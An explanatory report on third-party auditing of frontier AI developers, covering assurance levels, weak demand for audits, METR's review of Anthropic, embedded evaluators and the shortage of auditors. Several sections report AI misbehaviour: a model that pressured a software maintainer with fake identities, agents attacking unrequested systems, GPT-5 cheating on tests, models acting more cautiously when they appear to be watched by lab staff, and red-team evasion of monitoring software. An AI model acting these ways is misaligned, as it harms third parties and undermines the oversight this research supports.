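# Third-party audits of frontier AI models: who could provide them, and how insurers, regulators and investors could create demand

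## What an audit of a frontier AI developer is, and why few are bought

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside body checks whether the company's models and practices are as safe and secure as the company says, using some information that isn't public. Other industries have long relied on such checks. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, and independent laboratories test electrical goods before they go on sale. The practice has barely begun among the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

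A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest level yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its scores on a broad set of benchmarks are no more than a year behind the best. Laws more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which regulators can measure more easily but which track danger less closely. For example, the computing power used in a model's initial training has become a poorer guide as developers have shifted effort to later stages of training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. The developer is the company that trains a frontier model or greatly extends what an existing one can do. This excludes customers, such as a hospital that builds a booking assistant on another company's model.

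### One claim and five ways to check it

Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses to help make biological weapons. An outsider can check this claim in several ways, and people often use the names of these checks interchangeably.

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do or how it behaves. Here an evaluator would ask the model many questions about pathogens, some direct and some disguised, and count the refusals. The evaluator might also ask for a version with the safeguards removed, to learn how much help the model could give if the refusals failed. The worst answer the evaluator gets shows that the possible harm is at least that bad, but finding no harmful answers may only mean that the evaluator lacked time or skill.

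Verification is narrower and checks whether a single statement is true. If the developer reports that its model refused 99 per cent of a set of questions, the verifier asks the model the same questions again. A careful verifier also checks that the model being tested is the one customers use.

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims against stated criteria. The auditor may use evaluation and verification, but would then examine the company itself. The auditor would ask which other models the company runs and whether they also refuse harmful requests, who has the authority to switch the filters off, and what managers did the last time a test went badly.

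Certification is formal confirmation that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. In the European Union, many manufacturers may declare that their own goods meet the rules, but high-risk goods need a review by an accredited outside body. To certify the claim about biological weapons, somebody would first have to write a standard specifying which questions to test, what share of them the model must refuse, and under how determined an attack. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier systems that were nearly that detailed.

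Internal audit gives a company's board independent assurance about governance, risk management and internal controls, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The company may hire outsiders to do the work, but the audit is still internal because it serves the company. An internal auditor could establish whether the committee that approved the model's release ever saw the weapons tests, and would have better access than most outsiders get. But the report goes to the board, and the public has to rely on what the board says about it. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, gives a reason for caution about checks by insiders. Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, under powers delegated by the American aviation regulator, and in internal surveys 39 per cent of respondents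 perceived undue pressure from management.

Even an honest outside evaluation of the refusal claim could mislead its readers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a finding that is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. The public chatbot may refuse while an internal research model, or a version tuned for one large customer, complies. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. A user may break a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several chats. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without any filter. This is the main argument for auditing the whole company, and it seems strong because all of these things can happen even if the original test was sound.

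### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage of AVERI, a research institute devoted to AI auditing, led a 48-author proposal for frontier AI auditing. Several of his co-authors work for bodies that test or insure AI systems and stand to gain if the trade grows. Under the proposal's definition, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The second is included because a developer could otherwise pass by claiming very little. An auditor can easily confirm that a company "thought about safety" before a release, for example, but people learn little from that.

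The proposed scope covers deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand work to machines.

How much an outsider can rely on an audit's result depends on how thorough the audit was. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

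| Level | Duration and scope | Access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; one system | Queries to several versions of the model; its written reasoning; power to turn some filters off; a few internal documents and formal company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
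| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; one or more systems and wider company practice | Partial view of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
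| AAL-3, high | Several years; the whole company | Full access to models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; the whole company, including its hardware and sites | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice; several independently selected audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

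The most important difference is between the second and third levels. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but mostly have to assume that the company is not lying to them, while from AAL-3 up they look for lies. For the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of attempts drew no useful help from this one system. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure. Only an auditor working at AAL-3 or above could say with confidence that the company has no other large model, trained in secret and without the safeguards. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a hostile party must believe the answer, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

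For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the few leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They suggest defining that smaller group as, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if somebody invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 would become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment started soon.

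The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is therefore modest. The paper concedes that some other professions would not call it an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's own statements. The paper defends AAL-1 as better evidence than self-assessment, which is true, but a reader who sees "audit" in a press release may well imagine something closer to AAL-3.

Findings at any level also become outdated. A developer may change its filters, or the tools that a model can use, within days of the auditor's visit, and the authors want each finding to lapse when the conditions behind it change. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

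### Why developers buy so little of it

Frontier AI auditing, as the paper defines it, did not yet exist at the start of 2026. A shortage of qualified auditors explains part of this. The rest has to do with who bears the costs of an audit and who benefits.

The fee is the most visible cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels, though they warn that these figures are very uncertain. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. An audit also takes up engineers' and safety staff's time and may delay a launch by days or weeks. Both matter much more than the fee when a developer is racing competitors.

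A useful audit may also expose a developer's secrets, including model weights, training data and unreleased results, and an auditor who also works for a rival could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to the other. Finally, the auditor may find a fault, and news of it can reach the press, a regulator or an opposing lawyer. Managers may reasonably fear a written record of a fault more than a fault that nobody has yet described.

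Much of the benefit of an audit goes to people other than the developer. A bank that wants to use the model no longer has to run its own tests. An insurer has some evidence on which to base its price, and an investor has a better idea of what could go wrong. People who have never used the model face less risk of an attack planned with its help. The developer also benefits, since it may find a fault before it causes an incident, win a contract, or show a court that it took reasonable care. But it considers only its own benefits when deciding whether to buy an audit.

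Suppose an audit costs the developer $3 million in total and brings it $2 million in extra sales and avoided trouble, while everyone else gains $10 million. The audit would make society as a whole $9 million better off but leave the developer $1 million worse off, so the developer declines. Economists call the gain to others a positive externality. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a Frontier Economics study for the British government of AI checking services in general, lists this as one of four market barriers. The others are information asymmetries (one side of a deal knows more than the other), uncertainty about where the AI market is heading, and coordination failure.

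Information asymmetry and coordination failure further reduce demand for audits at the frontier. Customers cannot see how carefully a developer works, so a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one and spend less on keeping them. In principle audits would solve this, because once careful companies had them, a rival without one would look suspicious. But customers would have to know to ask for an audit and be able to tell a thorough one from a light one. Coordination fails because the industry shares a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back the whole nuclear power industry. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for a thorough audit is still exposed to the public reaction if a competitor's model causes a disaster.

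If every developer has to be audited, none can save money by going without. This may help explain why a developer would favour mandatory audits. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The main study of the other obstacles is *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI published in March 2026. "Assurance" here means the justified confidence that a check gives to people who cannot check for themselves. According to the study, demand for assurance comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, all of which are still weak. Pratt's post on the organisation's blog, *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, lists the reasons: regulators have not made clear what they expect, few companies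 know what an independent assessor could do for them, and companies worry about exposing proprietary systems and know little about the risks of newer ones. Wahl's summary of the study from the AI insurer Armilla, *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), includes another reason, which is that developers already employ their own testers and may see no need for others.

The study covers all kinds of AI and companies, and the barriers it lists do not affect frontier developers equally. These developers publish long documents about the risks of their models, so they are unlikely to be ignorant of them. It is more plausible that their customers are unaware of the risks and therefore do not press for audits. Secrecy and in-house expertise probably matter more at the frontier than anywhere else, because the secrets are worth more and the internal teams are among the best in the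 world.

At a workshop that the Partnership on AI helped to run in Glasgow in March 2026, 52 per cent of those present named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Of 76 people who answered a question about remedies, 46 per cent chose legislation and 41 per cent chose more openness, through incident reports and public registers of AI uses. People who attend a workshop on assurance are hardly a neutral sample. Pratt also reports that, according to assessors, clients request monitoring after a system's release less than any other service. This may matter more than the workshop results, because AAL-2 calls for some such monitoring and the levels above it cannot work without it.

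Weak demand and limited supply reinforce each other because developers hesitate to open their systems to assessors without a track record, and assessors cannot build one without access. Britain's AI assurance market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and included more than 524 companies, but independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Charitable funding covers some of the shortfall for assessments of general-purpose models, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes this funding as unpredictable.

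Four groups could supply the missing demand. Customers could refuse to buy from a developer without a credible audit, though this would not affect a company that sells nothing to businesses. Insurers could charge audited developers less, once they have a way to measure the risk. Investors could insist on a safety audit before investing, much as they insist on audited accounts. Governments could require audits by law, write them into public contracts or press developers to promise them. In the latest such promise, AI developers undertook to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

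More demand for audits would not by itself make them better. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* argues that a poorly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, Brundage and colleagues argue that a law shielding developers from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

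Whether a scheme avoids that fate depends on four terms. The first is who chooses and pays the auditor, since an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The second is whether the auditor has access only to the public product or also to the internal models, decision records and staff. The third is what the auditor must report, and to whom. Brundage and colleagues would send the full text to the board and in some cases to a regulator, and give the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. The fourth is what follows a bad finding, which could be a delayed release, a fine, a higher insurance premium or nothing.

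## METR's review of Anthropic: what outside evaluators do today

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let a small team from METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is one of the deepest outside examinations of a frontier developer so far.

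The question matters because a company whose models do much of the work of building their successors may produce each generation faster than the last, leaving less time to test it. An outsider can't answer it from the public product alone, and would need to know how well the unreleased models perform, how much computing power went into them and how many people worked on them.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

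METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the review. It interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores covered both released and unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR therefore relied heavily on numbers that Anthropic had collected for its own purposes. METR took no fee, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

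The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. They have risen 1.9 times as fast in the recent period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a gain that used to take a year now takes a little over six months.

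The figure depends considerably on the method. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to show improvement.

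METR weighed these numbers with the interviews and with evidence it could not publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved held this view, though apparently not all.

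METR was much less sure why the pace had doubled. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI adds 0.8 and Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

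Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. At the top of the assessment, METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR printed a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (roughly, how much more capability a developer gets from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

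Anthropic's reason is fair up to a point. Competitors would like to know how to double the pace of their research, and telling them would worsen the risk METR was studying. But in an assessment of research speed, the same reason covers nearly everything of interest, and Anthropic alone decided where it applied. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. But outside experts would at least have been able to disagree with METR's assessment, whereas now they can only decide how far to trust it.

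Anthropic also controlled the review's scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor that controlled the scope could have insisted on finishing the check.

METR disclosed two weaknesses of its own. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. The second weakness seems more serious, and refusing a fee doesn't fix it, because an evaluator still needs the developer to grant access.

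### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

While it had this access, METR also checked something Anthropic had already told the public. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues how dangerous its models are and why. In the August 2026 edition, it said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

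The private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two for the speed-up. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

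In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it matters because 2 is the threshold. The public sentence was not false, though it left out Anthropic's own doubt about which side of the threshold it was on. Only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. METR could not make the company act on the finding. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing the progress it expected rather than what current models had shown.

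In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) found larger faults in the same section of Anthropic's February report. That section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It published the original review alongside an updated one that covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the company had first submitted.

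### Tests, document reviews and break-in attempts

Most outside evaluations are shorter and narrower than METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic. The most common kind is probably a test of a single model shortly before its release. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 this way in 2025, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions to the usual tasks. METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. It also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist is sensible, but it works only if the company answers truthfully.

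Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Anthropic itself disclosed the advice in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and released a later version that it considered much improved.

Government institutes do similar work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse the same year. Here too, the developer published the account, and readers can't easily tell what a developer has chosen to leave out.

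Testing can go wrong. During an exercise that the British institute ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. The case gives developers a good reason, besides protecting commercial secrets, to be selective about who tests their strongest models.

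Document reviews give outside evaluators more access to a company's internal information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage its work in ways that could lead to disaster. A reviewer with both drafts can judge whether the redactions hide anything important. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer deliberately tried to manipulate the review.

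METR has also tried to defeat companies' internal defences. In the first half of 2026, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and with modest effort disabled or fooled the monitoring software meant to detect such agents. But the software did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If it had, it would have detected the plan almost immediately, and METR (2026) concluded that current models would find the same feat very hard because monitors can read their planning. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities there too. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

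METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the widest of these efforts, a pilot study involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might escape its control. Except in cases the report identifies, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions. This contrasts sharply with the November review. One possible explanation is that a month-long study of risks shared by four companies touches fewer trade secrets than an eleven-week study of why one of them is getting faster.

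On the AI Assurance Levels scale, a pre-release test of one model reaches AAL-1 at best, because it involves only a few weeks of queries and relies on the company's word. The November assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length, its interviews and its use of internal records on computing, but it covered only one question. A full AAL-2 audit would also examine security, safeguards against misuse and how managers decide on releases. None of this work comes near AAL-3, the level at which auditors start to look for lies, so a developer determined to mislead METR in 2026 could probably have done so.

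### Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 12 September 2026 to make outside access permanent. He had come to believe that the industry should improve its models more slowly, partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A company's promise to slow down does little to reassure competitors if they cannot tell whether the company is keeping it.

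Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of them. Anthropic's own publications run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei says they are not enough because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

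Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the proposal look slightly stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor answers to a public authority and can use its legal powers, whereas an evaluator at an AI company is there with the company's permission. If governments required the arrangement for everyone, as Amodei wants, this difference would narrow, depending on the powers that came with the requirement.

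Two critics who spoke to Krywko thought the plan was weak for other reasons. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people. But he also fears that auditors who have a badge and a desk, and who go to staff drinks on Fridays, will come to see the employees as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

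Chiodo's two points are in some tension, since an auditor cannot question staff closely for months without getting to know them. The job offer to a METR team member shows that the concern is more than theoretical. Developers and evaluators recruit from the same small pool, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the company one day has a reason to be agreeable even if they never socialize with its staff. Moving evaluators between companies would weaken such ties, but each move would lose some knowledge of how a company works.

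The other objection is to the right to redact. Amodei's proposal leaves evaluators free to publish but lets Anthropic remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo considers the game "already lost" once a company reserves that right in its first proposal. Amodei answers that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards is unconvinced and expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

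METR's November publications disclosed an unwelcome finding, that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold without announcing it. METR also reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But most of the best evidence was left out, at least partly for openly commercial reasons. A rule that protects unfavourable findings does not protect the evidence behind them, and without that evidence a finding is easier for a company to dispute and for everyone else to ignore.

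### The arrangement in practice

METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

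Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the British institute, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). This avoids the conflict of interest over payment better than most audit arrangements do, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator.

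The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out more precise publication terms than Amodei's essay. Anthropic cannot veto a publication and may demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its model architectures. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms look tighter than the right to redact "any non-public information" that applied to the November assessment, though how much tighter will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories.

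Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria for a good evaluator include expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company under evaluation or depending on it financially.

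Accenture is an odd fit for that last requirement. It makes some of its money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The money might well relieve the shortage of evaluators, but a joint investment plan of that size gives Accenture more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than METR has. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

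Other developers have been slower. Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the idea in September, but by mid-October OpenAI had not announced any plan to bring in evaluators, IT之家 reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, alongside a separate principle on testing and auditing.

### Models that behave differently for different people

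Even an evaluator with complete access and perfect independence has to interpret the model's behavior under test, and that behavior may depend on who is testing it. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, examined this in August 2026 by giving frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Any consistent difference in the answers therefore had to come from the change of identity.

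The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious and the models' reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer show such recognition. He told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

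For an auditor, the direction of the effect matters more than its average size. Suppose a model helps with 2 in 100 dangerous requests from ordinary users but only 1 in 100 from someone who appears to be a lab employee. The difference is only one percentage point, but an auditor who appeared to be an employee would report half the true risk. Embedding evaluators in the company could make this error more likely if using a company laptop and account makes them look like staff to the model.

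The finding also weakens a safeguard that evaluators already use. METR's confidence that GPT-5 was not hiding its abilities came partly from reading the model's reasoning. That method catches a model whose written reasoning speculates about who is asking, but it is much less useful when a model adjusts its behaviour without leaving a trace.

Chiodo's remedy is to sample what the model does when it has no reason to think it is being watched, such as in ordinary use. Steinhardt doubts that reading random conversations would be enough, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A rare and dangerous request may never appear in the sample, and an unreleased model has no ordinary users to sample. Evaluators seem to need both methods. They can pose the dangerous questions in tests, then compare the model's conduct on everyday tasks in the tests with its conduct on similar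 tasks in real use, and treat any gap as a sign that the test results are too favorable. This requires the developer to share records of real use, which outsiders with access only to the model don't have.

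## Finding enough qualified auditors: AVERI's proposal for mixed teams

Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026, together with the 48-author paper on frontier AI auditing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser. He left in October 2024, convinced that developers "kind of write their own rules" about outside testing.

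AVERI is a non-profit think tank. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough to employ 14 people for two years. Its funders include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants someone to check compliance with them. Some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives, have also donated. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, no donor provides most of the funding, and five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

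An auditor with these donors would face questions about its independence. METR's rules would forbid the employees' gifts but allow the free use of models. The donations matter less at AVERI because it does not want to sell audits. For the same reason, it gains nothing from writing standards its own auditors could easily meet. AVERI plans a few pilot audits with developers and otherwise works on standards and tools. One tool, BenchRisk, rates the quality of benchmarks, so an auditor inside a company could report how good the company's private tests are without revealing them.

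Other organisations must therefore do the audits. Brundage expects existing accounting, assurance and testing firms to enter the field, or start-ups to form. He told Kahn that they could assemble "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a penetration-testing firm (whose staff break into computer systems with the owner's permission), an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university.

### The skills an audit needs

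Checking a developer's claim that its model refuses to help make biological weapons requires several kinds of expertise. A machine-learning engineer draws out the model's full abilities, including any it may be hiding. A biologist judges whether an answer would really help an attacker. A security tester attacks the filters and finds out who could copy the model's weights. A trained auditor samples the company's records, checks whether the release committee saw the bad results, and documents the work well enough for another auditor to repeat it. If the audit also covers emotional dependence on chatbots, the team needs a social scientist.

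Hardly anyone can do everything these audits require. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that every kind of AI auditor needs to know about risks and their remedies, regulation and ethics, and the sector they are working in. Governance auditors also need skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex systems.

The members of a mixed team together have the skills an audit needs, but they can miss tasks that each assumes someone else has done. For example, the biologist may assume that the engineer tested the released version of the model, while the engineer assumes that the auditor checked which version it was. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including the parts done by subcontractors. They concede that the lead could be in charge in name only, while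 a subcontractor does all the real work. To guard against this, they suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. An accountant who has to sign has a good reason to keep asking about biology they don't understand.

### Evidence of a shortage

Brundage and colleagues asked funders to pay for regular measurements of the world's audit capacity. For now, the evidence is mostly statements from employers and experts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI calls ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one. A newspaper column republished in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes AI auditing as a profession that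 does not exist.

Britain's AI assurance companies employ about 12,500 people, but they serve every kind of business that uses AI, and many of them have no experience of frontier models. The companies tell the government that they already struggle to find staff with the full range of skills.

METR had only 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said she could raise the money to make METR many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, while AVERI's whole budget, including overheads, works out at about $464,000 per person per year.

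Kahn reports that developers often use lucrative offers to lure away people with the right mix of skills. Neither Kahn nor 金融界 gives a developer's salary to compare with METR's, so the size of the gap is unclear. Salary may not be the main part of the gap, because a developer can also pay in shares, which may become very valuable if it lists on a stock exchange. A non-profit has nothing similar to offer. Shares also make it harder for researchers to move from developers to auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees may find shares in a private company hard to sell quickly. Until they sell, they fail Anthropic's test of independence.

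People move in both directions between AI companies and outside organizations. Before founding METR, Barnes worked at OpenAI and with the chief scientist of DeepMind (METR, *Beth Barnes*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late summer 2026, believing that AI companies were on course to impose unprecedented risks on society (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Joe Carlsmith left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI progress for the same funder, now works at METR. These are too few examples to show which direction is more common.

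### A counterpart for every role

Maurice Chiodo, the AI auditor who criticised Amodei's plan, told Krywko that an audit team should have expertise matching each role on the development team. If the developer has someone who chooses training data and no auditor understands that job, he said, "that role can't be audited".

The best argument for this rule is that specialists can tell when records are missing. An engineer who has run large training jobs knows which logs they normally produce and will notice if one is absent, but an accountant would not.

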